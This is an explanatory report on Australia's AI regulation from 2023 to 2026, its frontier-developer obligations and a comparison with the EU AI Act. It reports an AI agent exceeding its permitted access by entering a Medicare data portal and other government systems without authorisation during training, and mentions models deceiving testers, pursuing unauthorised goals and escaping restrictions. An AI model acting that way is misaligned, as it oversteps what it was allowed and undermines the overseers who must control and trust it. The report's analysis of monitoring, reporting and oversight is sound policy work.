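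In July 2023, a royal commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor and audit them. The government accepted both recommendations. By April 2026, the Attorney-General's Department had consulted on a technology-neutral framework with safeguards and transparency requirements, but was still developing it. The framework is for government services, so it would not cover hiring by a private hospital.

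### An expert survey that found current measures inadequate

The reviews covered particular laws. For its AI Legislation Stress Test, the charity Good Ancestors instead surveyed 64 experts in August 2025 about dangers from general-purpose AI that may fall outside every regulator's responsibility. Panel members came from universities, law firms and AI labs, and had expertise in AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), the press release that announced the results.

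For each of five threats, the experts judged whether the government's current measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least moderate harm in Australia within five years, and how bad the harm could be. "Moderate" meant at least nine deaths or A$20 million in damage, and "high impact" meant at least 41 deaths or A$200 million. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission on cybersecurity policy, gives the results.

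| Threat | Measures inadequate | At least moderate harm likely | High impact if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent does its task badly | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| An AI agent pursues a goal nobody authorised | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| People misuse models that anyone can download and modify | 86% | 52% | 67% |
| AI helps people make weapons or attack computers | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| Developers lose control of an AI system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

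Few of the experts thought loss of control was likely, but 54% thought it would be catastrophic if it happened, with over 1,000 deaths or A$20 billion in damage. That may be why so many of them wanted stronger measures against it.

Good Ancestors, the survey's sponsor, had a clear interest in the outcome because it campaigns for an AI Act. Its representative Greg Sadler was the report's lead author. The press release doesn't explain how the group picked the experts, and two of the three outside contributors it quotes work on AI safety or governance. People who worry about AI are also more likely to accept an invitation to such a survey. The results are therefore best read as the opinion of a concerned group. Small differences mean little because each expert accounts for about 1.6 percentage points.

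The percentages of experts who rated measures inadequate are still too high to be fully explained by a moderately biased panel. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare-linked data portal without authorisation, roughly as the survey had described. The incident supports the panel's view of that threat but doesn't confirm the experts' estimates of deaths or financial damage.

The survey is weaker evidence about ordinary high-risk AI because none of the five threats resembles a biased hiring tool. The experts rated the government's measures as a whole, so their answers don't show which Acts fail or how to amend them. The press release conceded that existing regulators could deal with some risks if they had enough money and worked together. It argued that developers should manage the remaining risks, and that expecting businesses to do so is like telling drivers to install their own airbags.

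### The reply to the Senate and the July 2026 priorities

The government tabled its reply to the Senate committee on 1 April 2026, about 16 months after the committee recommended a dedicated law for high-risk AI. Instead of responding directly to that recommendation, the government grouped the committee's recommendations by theme and described existing policy under each. Readers have to infer from its support for existing law that it had rejected an AI Act.

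Its section on jobs relies on a study that found only 4% of workers were in occupations highly exposed to automation and expected the largest effects on employment to be at least a decade away. The study was based on the abilities of GPT-4, a model released in 2023. Models were far more capable by 2026, so the study is poor evidence about how soon workplace law will need to change.

The reply is more useful on the right to an explanation. A 2022 review of the Privacy Act proposed letting people ask for meaningful information about how an organisation makes substantially automated decisions. The nurse could have used that right to find out about the employment gaps. The government wrote that it was considering the idea as part of its work on government services, so it may never apply to private employers.

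On 20 July 2026 six ministers announced five consumer-safety priorities. None was a new law, and they were at different stages that month.

| Priority | Lead minister | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A digital duty of care, requiring AI companies to anticipate and reduce harm | Communications | Promised in late 2024; consultation since 2025; not yet law |
| Further privacy reform | Attorney-General | First set of changes passed in 2024; consultation planned on the second |
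| AI safety at work | Employment and Workplace Relations | One of five topics for a forum of government, employers and unions |
| Consumer protection against personalised "surveillance" pricing and problems with AI agents that shop | Assistant Minister for Productivity, Competition, Charities and Treasury | Examining options |
| Rules for automated decisions by federal agencies | Attorney-General | Framework still in development, three years after the Robodebt report |

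Most of these would do little for the nurse. She isn't shopping or dealing with a federal agency, and the duty of care mainly concerns the safety of people using digital services. Privacy reform could help her if it included a right to an explanation from private employers. The workplace forum could propose rules for hiring tools, but the ministers didn't announce any.

### The critics and the government's answer

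Fraser, the Queensland law academic, argued that the July priorities were mostly old initiatives the government had neglected for months or years. He thought it odd to present consumer risks as a new priority nine months after Treasury had found the law basically adequate. He also complained that nobody was clearly in charge of coordinating the initiatives. The government had spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up a body of AI experts, then abandoned it in February 2026 with little explanation.

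Goldenfein and colleagues had made a similar point in December, saying the claim that Australian law was strong and stable would have been more believable if the plan had included a timetable for the backlog of promised reforms, from privacy to automated decisions. Technology-neutral law works only if governments maintain it. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group, compared the policy to the "light touch" privacy principles of 2000, which it called an abject failure.

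Others focused on particular gaps. Macdonald, in *Government light touch regulation*, argued that Australia was out of step with governments acting to prevent workplace harms from AI. Bello y Villarino and Fraser (2026), in *Australia’s official plan for AI safety*, complained that the plan amounted to little more than "a single dot point", and that even the government's measures for openness about its own AI had disappointing results.

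In his July speech, Charlton responded to criticism that the regulation was weak by saying that working through existing agencies meant "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors". Parliament did act quickly on sexual deepfakes, where a short amendment to criminal law was enough. Other measures have been slower. The privacy disclosure duty will start two years after it became law, and the digital duty of care was still only a promise well over a year after the government made it. An AI Act might have taken just as long, but so far the government's approach has been fast only for narrow problems that nearly everyone wants to solve.

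In the same speech, Charlton said that "we do not let aircraft fly without airworthiness certification", and that unaligned AI should not run critical infrastructure either. His comparison supports checking systems before use, which existing law requires for medical devices but not for most AI. Four months later, Albanese announced mandatory safeguards for frontier developers, including independent checks of their models, according to The Straits Times.

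## Mandatory rules for frontier AI developers in 2026

The first binding AI rules that Albanese promised in 2026 were mostly about electricity, water and copyright. He announced them in a July speech at the University of Sydney, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. He promised rules on model safety only in November, after an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems without permission. Neither set of rules is law yet, and the government expects to introduce legislation early in 2027.

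### Power, water and copyright

The Australian AI Standards would put several legal duties on large data centres. According to the Prime Minister's July release, each centre would have to underwrite its own new power supply, which usually means guaranteeing enough money for someone to build it. Each would also have to pay its full share of grid connection costs, cut its power use when the grid needed it, and use water as efficiently as possible. *Prime Minister announces national AI regulation*, by the law firm Gadens, adds that centres would have to supply the grid with at least as much power as they draw from it and pay for any extra water infrastructure. SBS reported that the legislation would strengthen the expectations for data centres that the government published in March.

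A data centre that draws a steady 100 megawatts uses about 876,000 megawatt-hours a year. A solar farm that averages a quarter of its maximum output would need 400 megawatts of capacity to match that, and would still produce nothing at night. So if the standards measure generation over a year, a centre could comply and still strain the grid on a winter evening. The duty to cut power use deals with this problem if the operator can pause its work at short notice.

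None of these duties concerns how a model behaves. They apply only to buildings in Australia, so a company could train a model overseas and sell it to Australians without having to meet any of them. The overseas company behind the hospital network's hiring tool may well be in that position.

The copyright promise was broader. Artists, writers, musicians and journalists would keep control over the use and price of their work, and no company could train a model on it without their consent. The Attorney-General is consulting on how to design these protections, which is hard because much of the training happens in other countries. Australia could fairly easily enforce a consent rule against companies that train models locally, but it also wants more companies to train there. Anna-Maria Arabia, the chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, called the existing copyright licensing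 arrangements the main barrier to training models in Australia, according to *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026). If a stricter rule kept training overseas, Australian creators might gain little from it.

The government also set up the Office of AI within the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet on 15 July. The office coordinates the agencies that are designing the standards, and the department gave it a second job, to "unlock AI training in Australia". It is therefore helping to write rules for an industry it is also trying to attract. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors raised a similar concern about the National AI Centre in 2024.

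Politicians on both sides criticised the office. The Greens senator David Shoebridge complained that it would have no statutory powers, calling it "a single door" in the Prime Minister's office. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, expected "more bureaucracy". Shoebridge was right about the powers, though an office that drafts legislation doesn't need the power to issue fines. Whether Taylor was right depends on the final design, because the government promised that a single set of standards would speed up approvals.

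The federal government also needs the states and wants to work with them on where data centres are built. It planned to take its approach in August to National Cabinet, where the Prime Minister meets state and territory leaders. Consultation on the standards was under way by early October.

Academics writing for the ADM+S Centre called the standards and the new office "a good starting point". They added that nobody yet knew how, or how well, the government would keep its promises, and that it had much more to do on risks such as deepfakes and unsafe health apps.

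### The Medicare statistics portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency that pays Medicare and welfare benefits, runs the site. The model was a prototype that OpenAI was still training, according to The Straits Times.

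The agent accessed both public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). It also reached three other systems, according to Guardian reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). Albanese described the incident's effect on personal privacy as minor. He said there was a "clear indication" that the agent had not obtained anybody's personal details, but he thought a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious.

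The way OpenAI disclosed the incident caused much of the anger. OpenAI learned of the incident in August but did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in. It notified Services Australia by email, using a generic public inbox that staff checked once a day. The public found out later that month. On 29 September OpenAI apologised and admitted it "should have handled our response better". In October the Guardian reported that the company had used AI to help write the email.

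The choice of inbox was careless, but it probably added a day at most to the delay. OpenAI discovered the incident at some point in August, so it went unnoticed for 44 to 74 days, and the company then took another 10 to 40 days to report it. A rule requiring companies to report incidents soon after discovering them would have shortened only the second, shorter period. OpenAI would have needed to watch its agents more closely to discover the incident sooner.

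OpenAI appears to have accepted this. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had added monitoring that lets staff stop training if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He also said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents, Xinhua reported. That support makes it harder for other developers to argue that reporting is unworkable. But reporting is probably one of the cheaper duties for a large company, and Kwon's statement didn't commit OpenAI to supporting a regulator, fines or outside evaluation.

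### What the rapid review recommended

The government commissioned a rapid review in September. The Prime Minister's department ran it with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency. The review wasn't independent, because these are all government bodies and one of them runs the website that the agent entered, but the reviewers criticised the government as well as OpenAI.

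PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concluded that OpenAI's first disclosure was inadequate in timing and method, although the company had been constructive since. It also found that the government's procedures for handling cyber incidents worked well for malicious attacks but were not designed for an AI agent that misbehaved during training. Officials weren't sure whether the incident was new, so they did not consider its wider implications early enough. The review predicted more incidents of this kind and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had since revealed comparable ones outside Australia.

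The review made 18 recommendations, and the government accepted them all. How far this commits the government depends on how each recommendation is worded. Those on cooperation are more direct than the others. The first is to strengthen information sharing with frontier developers, including by engaging with an Australian taskforce that OpenAI has set up. The second is to keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them.

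The recommendations on new duties and penalties are much more tentative:

- **Recommendation 3** is to "consider" mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour (an AI system acting against its developer's intentions).
- **Recommendation 4** is to "explore" ways to support prompt reporting of incidents and near misses, such as legal protection for those who disclose them.
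- **Recommendation 8** is for officials to "consider" changes to the criminal law.

The government can therefore accept recommendation 3, consider a reporting duty for a year and decide against it without breaking its commitment. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) noted that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. Albanese made a firmer promise on the same day, announcing that developers would have to notify the government of incidents.

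Much of the rest of the review covers the government's own defences. The reviewers wanted technical agencies and the National Cyber Security Coordinator to share information faster. They also urged agencies to replace old technology, connect fewer systems to the internet and use AI to defend the rest. These measures would help against any intruder, including an AI whose developer never reports anything.

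#### Criminal law and protected reports

Recommendation 8 includes two ideas, which the government could adopt separately or together. One is criminal penalties for companies that egregiously break regulations. The other is a new "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful and the company "fails to take reasonable steps" to stop it. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the offence depends on what precautions the company took. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

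This could make a big difference after an incident like the one in June, which OpenAI said was unintentional. A prosecutor would probably struggle to prove that the company meant its agent to enter a government website, but might be able to show that it had not monitored the agent properly. It is hard to decide which steps are reasonable when developers don't fully understand how their models behave. Published industry practice might help a court, though it would favour companies if the whole industry was lax.

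Recommendations 4 and 8 also conflict somewhat. The review modelled the protection for disclosures on the "limited use" rules in Australian cybersecurity law, which restrict what agencies can do with information companies give them about attacks. If a developer fears that its incident report will become evidence in a criminal trial, its lawyers may advise it to report as little as possible. But overly broad protection could let a company escape punishment by confessing quickly. One solution would be to protect the contents of a prompt report but allow prosecutors to use evidence they find elsewhere. Protection matters most for near misses, because outsiders are unlikely to discover them.

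OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the Medicare incident. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws.

### The six obligations and the AI safety regulator

The government announced six obligations for frontier AI companies on 10 November. Each company would have to:

1. maintain security controls at every stage of developing and deploying its models
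2. identify and manage the serious risks associated with them
3. notify the government rapidly of incidents
4. allow independent evaluation of its models
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
6. respond to updated standards and rules as the technology changes.

A new AI safety regulator would enforce the rules. The government plans to put them in the same legislation as the duties for data centres and the copyright protections. This could save time, but a dispute over copyright in song lyrics or electricity for data centres could delay a rule about reporting security breaches.

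News reports differ on how settled the six obligations are. Xinhua reported Albanese as saying that the standards "will require" independent evaluation, security controls and notification of incidents, while the Guardian reported that the government would "consider" the obligations. One report described an AI safety regulator that the government "has established", although the regulator cannot exist until Parliament creates it. Nobody has a new legal duty yet, whichever report is right.

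#### Which companies the obligations would cover

The obligations would apply to all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). The government's definition of a frontier company leaves unclear which companies are included, and the meaning of "operate" is also unclear. OpenAI would presumably be covered because it has Australian customers and is involved in building a large data centre near Sydney. A foreign developer that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download, but has no Australian office or paying customers, might not be covered.

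The drafters will also have to choose between regulating companies and regulating the models they supply to Australians. The model in the June incident was still a prototype, so a law that covered only models on sale in Australia could have missed it. A law that covered everything a frontier company developed would have included it, wherever it was trained. The first obligation refers to "all stages" of development, which suggests that the government prefers the broader approach.

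#### What each obligation might require

The duty to notify needs a deadline and a defined starting point. OpenAI took at least ten days to report the incident after discovering it, so it would have missed a one-week deadline. But if the deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors its agents badly has more time after an incident to report it than one that monitors them well. The security obligation could fix this if it includes a minimum standard of monitoring.

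The drafters also have to decide what counts as an incident. So's summary refers to "cybersecurity incidents", whereas the rapid review covered AI safety more generally, "including but not limited to" misaligned behaviour. Under the narrower definition, a company that found its model deceiving its testers might not have to report it if the model hadn't broken into a computer system.

Independent evaluators who see a model only just before its release won't catch a problem that arises during training, as one did in June. If they see it earlier, the company has to let outsiders inspect its most valuable unfinished work. The defence minister, Richard Marles, wanted independent assessment as part of better risk management, but the government hasn't said who would choose the evaluators or whether a bad result could stop a release.

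Publishing a safety framework lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its behaviour, but the duty to publish is weak on its own because a company can make modest promises and keep them all. The value of the sixth obligation depends on who updates the standards and how quickly, since frontier models can change a lot in the time Parliament takes to amend an Act.

#### Penalties and expertise

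The government has said that the regulator could impose "significant" penalties but has not given a maximum. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist who served on the government's AI Expert Group in 2024, doubted that any fine would work on companies this rich. He wanted the people in charge of them to be criminally liable, because "it's almost impossible to fine them enough". A fine of A$50 million would be about nine hours' revenue for a company that takes in A$50 billion a year. Setting the maximum as a share of revenue would mostly solve this problem, although the regulator would still have to collect the money from a company whose assets are mainly overseas.

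White reported that the regulator would work with the AI Safety Institute on technical oversight. The institute has a small budget, and for now its access to models depends on developers' cooperation. Legally requiring developers to allow evaluation would improve that access considerably, but the institute would still need enough skilled people to use it or to judge the work of outside evaluators.

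An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would work with the government on the legislation and was examining the recommendations and safety measures. Arabia welcomed the obligations but thought the regulator would be effective only if Australia joined the frontier AI supply chain, particularly by attracting computing power for training. Her argument resembles the review's point about leverage. A developer with a data centre in Sydney has more to lose from ignoring an Australian regulator than one that only sells subscriptions there. But the investment can also give the developer leverage, because a government that has spent years attracting it may be reluctant to fine the investor.

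### What the parliamentary committee wanted

The Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence had sent Albanese its early advice on 12 October, four weeks before he announced the obligations. According to Xinhua, its letter recommended that:

- independent experts should work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents
- security agencies should get early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
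- the government should immediately review how it protects its own data
- the government should review copyright settings, because companies overseas train models on Australian work without paying for it
- Parliament should have an ongoing inquiry to monitor AI and quickly review new rules when necessary.

The first of these goes further than the November obligation to allow independent evaluation. An outside evaluator might test a model for a few weeks, while an expert inside the company could notice a problem in the middle of a training run. An inside expert would probably have been more useful in June. But experts who spend every day with a company's staff may come to see its risks the way the staff do, so it matters a lot who appoints and pays them.

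The second measure would give Australian agencies early access only to models that a company wanted to train in Australia. OpenAI could keep training its agents elsewhere, and those agents could still reach Australian websites. The November obligations are better on this point because they would apply to any frontier company operating in the country.

One senator was concerned about interference after the government was accused of vetting the letter, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). If the government did vet it, the letter is weaker evidence of what the committee would have recommended on its own. However, the recommendation for experts inside companies was more demanding than anything the government had announced at the time, so any vetting doesn't seem to have limited the letter to cautious recommendations.

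The committee's final report followed in November, with more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business, the committee supported an AI safety regulator and acknowledged that Albanese had already announced one. It wanted companies to pay Australian creators for work used to train AI models, with penalties for companies that refuse. It also repeated its call for a permanent parliamentary committee on AI.

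The committee backed data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, with national standards for their effects on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. It also wanted Australia to reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and set conditions for companies that train advanced models there.

The committee heard that staff in ordinary workplaces often experience AI as something managers impose on them. It recommended that the government encourage employers to consult workers earlier, before introducing an AI tool. The ACTU had long argued for earlier consultation but wanted it to be an enforceable right. Encouragement would leave the decision with the employer. The government has not yet responded to the report, and none of the report's recommendations is law.

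### How the obligations compare with the 2024 guardrails

Albanese defended the November rules by pointing to what had happened elsewhere "without guardrails or standards". His government had proposed its own guardrails two years earlier and then dropped them. The duties in the November rules and the dropped guardrails overlap in places, but the government designed them for different organisations.

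| Subject | Mandatory guardrails proposal, 2024 | Frontier obligations, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI and general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies operating in Australia |
| Accountability | Name responsible people and make accountability processes public | Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks |
| Risks | Assess and reduce the harms each system could do | Identify and manage serious risks associated with models |
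| Security and data | Protect systems; check the quality and origin of data | Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment |
| Testing | Test before use and monitor afterwards | Allow independent evaluation |
| Conformity assessment | Required before use, possibly by the developer itself | None announced |
| Incidents | Exchange information about faults along the supply chain | Notify the government rapidly |
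| Human control | Put a competent person in a position to intervene | None announced |
| Affected people | Tell them about AI decisions and let them complain | None announced |
| Records | Keep records and give them to authorities on request | None announced |
| Enforcement | Undecided | AI safety regulator |
| Legal status | Set aside in December 2025 | Not yet law |

The 2026 obligations are stricter on two points. Developers could not rely entirely on their own tests, and they would have to tell the government when something went wrong. Under the 2024 proposal, OpenAI might have had to tell the businesses that used its model about a fault, but this would have done little for Services Australia, which was a third party whose website the agent had entered, not a customer.

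The obligations give weaker protection to people affected by AI decisions. The government has announced no duty to tell them about a decision or let them challenge it. It makes sense not to impose these duties on a company that sells a general-purpose model, since it rarely knows whom its customers are making decisions about. The 2024 proposal gave them to deployers, but the 2026 obligations don't cover deployers.

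There are good reasons to start with frontier developers: they are few, they can easily afford to comply, and a serious failure could affect many countries at once. A small business that uses AI to write emails would have no obligations, which answers much of the Productivity Commission's concern about the cost of the guardrails. The June incident also revealed a specific gap in existing arrangements, which is the kind of evidence the commission had wanted before the government wrote new rules.

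But the incident doesn't show how often AI treats job applicants or patients unfairly. The government learned about the Medicare breach because OpenAI eventually reported it, whereas a hospital can't report bias in its hiring tool if it doesn't know the bias exists.

### The hiring tool under the new rules

If the general-purpose model behind the hospital network's hiring tool is among the most advanced in the world, the overseas company that made it would probably have to meet the six obligations. The vendor would probably not be covered, because a company doesn't become a frontier developer by adapting somebody else's model to rank applicants. The hospital network certainly wouldn't be covered. Under the 2024 proposal, all three would have had duties.

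Independent evaluation of the overseas company's model probably wouldn't help the nurse much. The evaluators would be more likely to test whether the model could break into computer systems than whether it marks down nurses with gaps in their employment. Even if they tested for bias, they would test the model before the vendor adapted it. If the tool learned from the vendor's old hiring records to penalise career breaks, the original model could still pass every test.

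The model may not be covered. Ranking job applications doesn't require the most capable AI available, so a vendor might well choose an older or smaller model to keep costs down. None of the three organisations would then owe any of the six duties, and the nurse would depend entirely on existing law, including the new privacy disclosure duty.

The new rules could help her with a different kind of harm. Suppose the network replaced the ranking tool with a frontier agent, and the agent opened her medical records without permission while checking her application. That looks much more like the Medicare incident, and the agent's developer might have to notify the government once it found out. If the same agent only ranked her last because she had cared for a relative, nobody would have to report it.

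### Renewed calls for rules on high-risk uses

This is why unions and some researchers kept asking for more. The November announcement did not include the workplace AI regulator the ACTU had asked for. The academics who welcomed the July standards had listed health apps among the risks that still needed attention. A health app can harm someone without using a frontier model. Shoebridge also said the Office of AI would not deliver "the protections Australians have been asking for".

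Albanese indicated in July that the government would consult employers, workers and unions about how workplaces adopt AI and train staff, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). The law firm noted that he didn't specifically address the threat to jobs. The five consumer-safety priorities that ministers announced the same month included AI safety at work, but no duty to test hiring software.

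The 2027 legislation would be an obvious place to add such a duty, since Parliament will already be debating who should test AI and who should check the results. But the AI safety regulator may not be the right body to enforce it. Its staff will need to understand how frontier agents escape their restrictions, which is very different from judging whether an employer had a good reason to prefer applicants without career gaps. The Australian Human Rights Commission already makes that kind of judgment, and it can investigate employers without waiting for a complaint. Parliament could give the commission a clear testing rule to enforce and leave frontier developers to the new regulator.

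## Comparison with the European Union's high-risk rules

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, will require vendors to test hiring software from December 2027. Regulators elsewhere had mostly issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, as Smuha noted in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, but the EU chose binding rules. The Act uses "deployer" in much the same way as the Australian proposals paper, and it calls a developer that sells a system under its own name a *provider*.

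### How the Act decides what is high-risk

An AI system can become high-risk by two routes, set out in the European Commission's *Article 6*.

The first route to high-risk status under the EU's AI Act is through product safety law. The system must be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by one of the European laws that the Act lists, such as those on medical devices and lifts. That law must also require an outside body to check the product before sale. The European Commission says both conditions must be met. Software that looks for tumours on hospital scans would usually meet both.

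The second route is a list of uses, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* reproduces. The list covers eight areas, including biometrics, education, employment and law enforcement. The Commission can add uses within those areas, but adding an area requires new legislation.

A system on the list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, it must do one of four things:

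- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- look for patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person reviews it properly
- prepare for an assessment that somebody else will make.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons before selling the system and register it in an EU database.

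The European Commission's guidance on classifying high-risk systems was due by 2 February 2026. The Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, and Secure Privacy, in *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, expected a final version by the end of the year. The guidelines won't be binding, and the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

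### The European list and the Australian principles

The Australian test would have started with the harm a system could cause, whatever its use, whereas the European test starts with the product or use and considers harm mainly when a provider claims the exemption. The two tests would often give the same result, but probably not for some of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' own examples.

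One example was a rostering system that ignores employees' caring duties. The European list covers software that allocates tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits. A system that harms carers because it ignores everyone's circumstances might therefore fall outside the list, unless a court decided that it affected the terms of their employment. Another example was a badly designed system for automated environmental approvals. The Australian principles included harm to the environment, but the European list has no entry for it.

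The pharmacy chatbot that answers questions about symptoms might be high-risk under the EU's rules, even though their list of high-risk uses doesn't clearly cover it. It would qualify under the rules for regulated products if it counted as a medical device that an outside body had to check.

Under the Australian proposal, an organisation could decide that its system was low-risk without telling anyone. The European exemption also addresses this weakness by requiring providers to register exempt systems, so a regulator can search the database and ask for the reasoning behind a doubtful claim. Registration won't catch a provider that wrongly believes its product isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

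### The guardrails matched to the Act

The department cited specific articles of the Act for six of its ten guardrails. The table gives the closest European duty for each guardrail.

| Australian guardrail | Closest duty in the EU Act | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability | Quality management system (Article 17) | Australia would have included deployers and made organisations publish their processes |
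| 2. Risk management | Risk management system (Article 9); rights impact assessment by some deployers (Article 27) | Australia would have made every deployer manage the risks of its own use |
| 3. Data and security | Data quality and bias checks (Article 10); cybersecurity (Article 15) | Australia would have added Indigenous data sovereignty |
| 4. Testing and monitoring | Testing (Article 9); accuracy (Article 15); monitoring after sale (Article 72) | The EU also requires reports of serious incidents to regulators (Article 73) |
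| 5. Human control | Design for human oversight (Article 14); competent overseers (Article 26) | Little difference |
| 6. Informing people | Notice of high-risk decisions (Article 26); notices about chatbots and AI-generated content (Article 50) | The EU's duties on chatbots and content also cover low-risk AI |
| 7. Challenge | Complaint to a regulator (Article 85); right to an explanation (Article 86) | Australia would have required an internal complaints process |
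| 8. Supply chain | Instructions for deployers (Article 13); cooperation between suppliers (Article 25) | The EU requires some suppliers to make written agreements |
| 9. Records | Technical documentation (Article 11); automatic logs (Article 12) | Little difference |
| 10. Conformity assessment | Conformity assessment (Article 43); registration (Article 49) | Australia hadn't decided who would do the assessment, and proposed no public database |

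The lists are similar enough that a company complying with one would have done most of what the other requires. They differ more in how they divide obligations between providers and deployers. Most of the Act's obligations fall on providers, as *AI Act overview* (2024) points out, while the Australian paper gave deployers a role in nearly every guardrail.

The biggest omission from the Australian list, compared with the EU rules, was incident reporting. Deployers would have told developers about faults, but neither would have had a general duty to tell a regulator. The biggest addition was an internal complaints process, which would have been quicker for a rejected applicant than complaining to a regulator, but the organisation would have been judging its own decision.

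The Act also bans some practices outright, including social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. Australia had only asked whether it should ban anything.

### General-purpose models and fines

Australia proposed applying its guardrails to every general-purpose AI model. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for these models, in two tiers. All providers must document their models, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, with some exceptions for open-source models.

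The second tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or attack. A small model that sorts a hospital's email would stay in the first tier, so the Act largely avoids the problem in the Australian proposal, where harmless and dangerous models would have the same duties. The six obligations that Australia announced for frontier developers in November 2026 are much closer to this second tier than to the 2024 guardrails.

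The fines have several levels:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for using a banned practice
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaching the main high-risk duties, a figure that Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?* also gives
- up to €15 million or 3% for breaches by providers of general-purpose models
- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators misleading information.

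The maximum fine for large companies is whichever amount is higher. For small companies that breach the high-risk duties, it is whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000. That is well below the A$1 million fine that, in the earlier example, would make skipping a bias test cost more on average than doing it. But a regulator could also order the vendor's tool off the market, which might worry the vendor more.

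### The hiring tool under the Act

Suppose the hospital network were in Ireland, and the vendor started selling its ranking tool there in 2028.

The vendor would be the provider, and its tool would be on the EU's high-risk list. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, including CV-screening software, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Employment* gives an automated matching and ranking tool as an example.

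The vendor might claim the exemption for preparatory tasks because recruiters make the final decision, but the claim would almost certainly fail. Ranking people by their suitability for a job is profiling, which rules out the exemption. The European Commission also considers a similar job-matching system ineligible, because that system's recommendations directly affect which candidates employers see.

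The vendor would then have to examine its training data for bias, test the tool, design it so that recruiters could overrule it, and write technical documentation. The Act does not specify how equally the tool must treat men and women. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, so the vendor would certify its own tool, register it and put it on the market.

If the vendor later discovered that the tool was discriminating unlawfully against women, it would probably have to report this to the regulator, because the Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Australia's planned duty to notify the government of incidents applies to frontier developers, so it probably wouldn't cover this vendor.

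The hospital network, as the deployer, would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the tool's performance, keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent staff to oversee it. It would also have to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. Because it provides health care, it might have to assess the effects on people's rights before using the tool.

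Under the EU rules, the nurse would learn that software had ranked her. She could ask for a clear explanation of its role and the main reasons for the decision, which might reveal that her career break had counted against her. She could also complain to the regulator. An equality body investigating her case could obtain the vendor's documentation through that regulator, whereas in Australia she would probably have to persuade a court to order its release. Even with these measures, the bias might go undetected.

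The overseas company would have its own duties for the general-purpose model. It would also need a written agreement with the vendor covering the information and technical access the vendor needed to comply. A small vendor might not get these just by asking.

### When the Act applies to an Australian company

A company doesn't need an office in Europe to come under the Act. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes its application to companies that place AI on the EU market as global. An Australian company is covered if it:

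- sells an AI system or general-purpose model in the EU
- uses an AI system at a business located in the EU
- provides or uses a system elsewhere, but the system's output is used in the EU.

A Sydney vendor that sells its ranking tool to the Irish network is therefore a provider under the Act and needs a representative in the EU. This is true even if it runs the software in Sydney and emails the rankings to Dublin.

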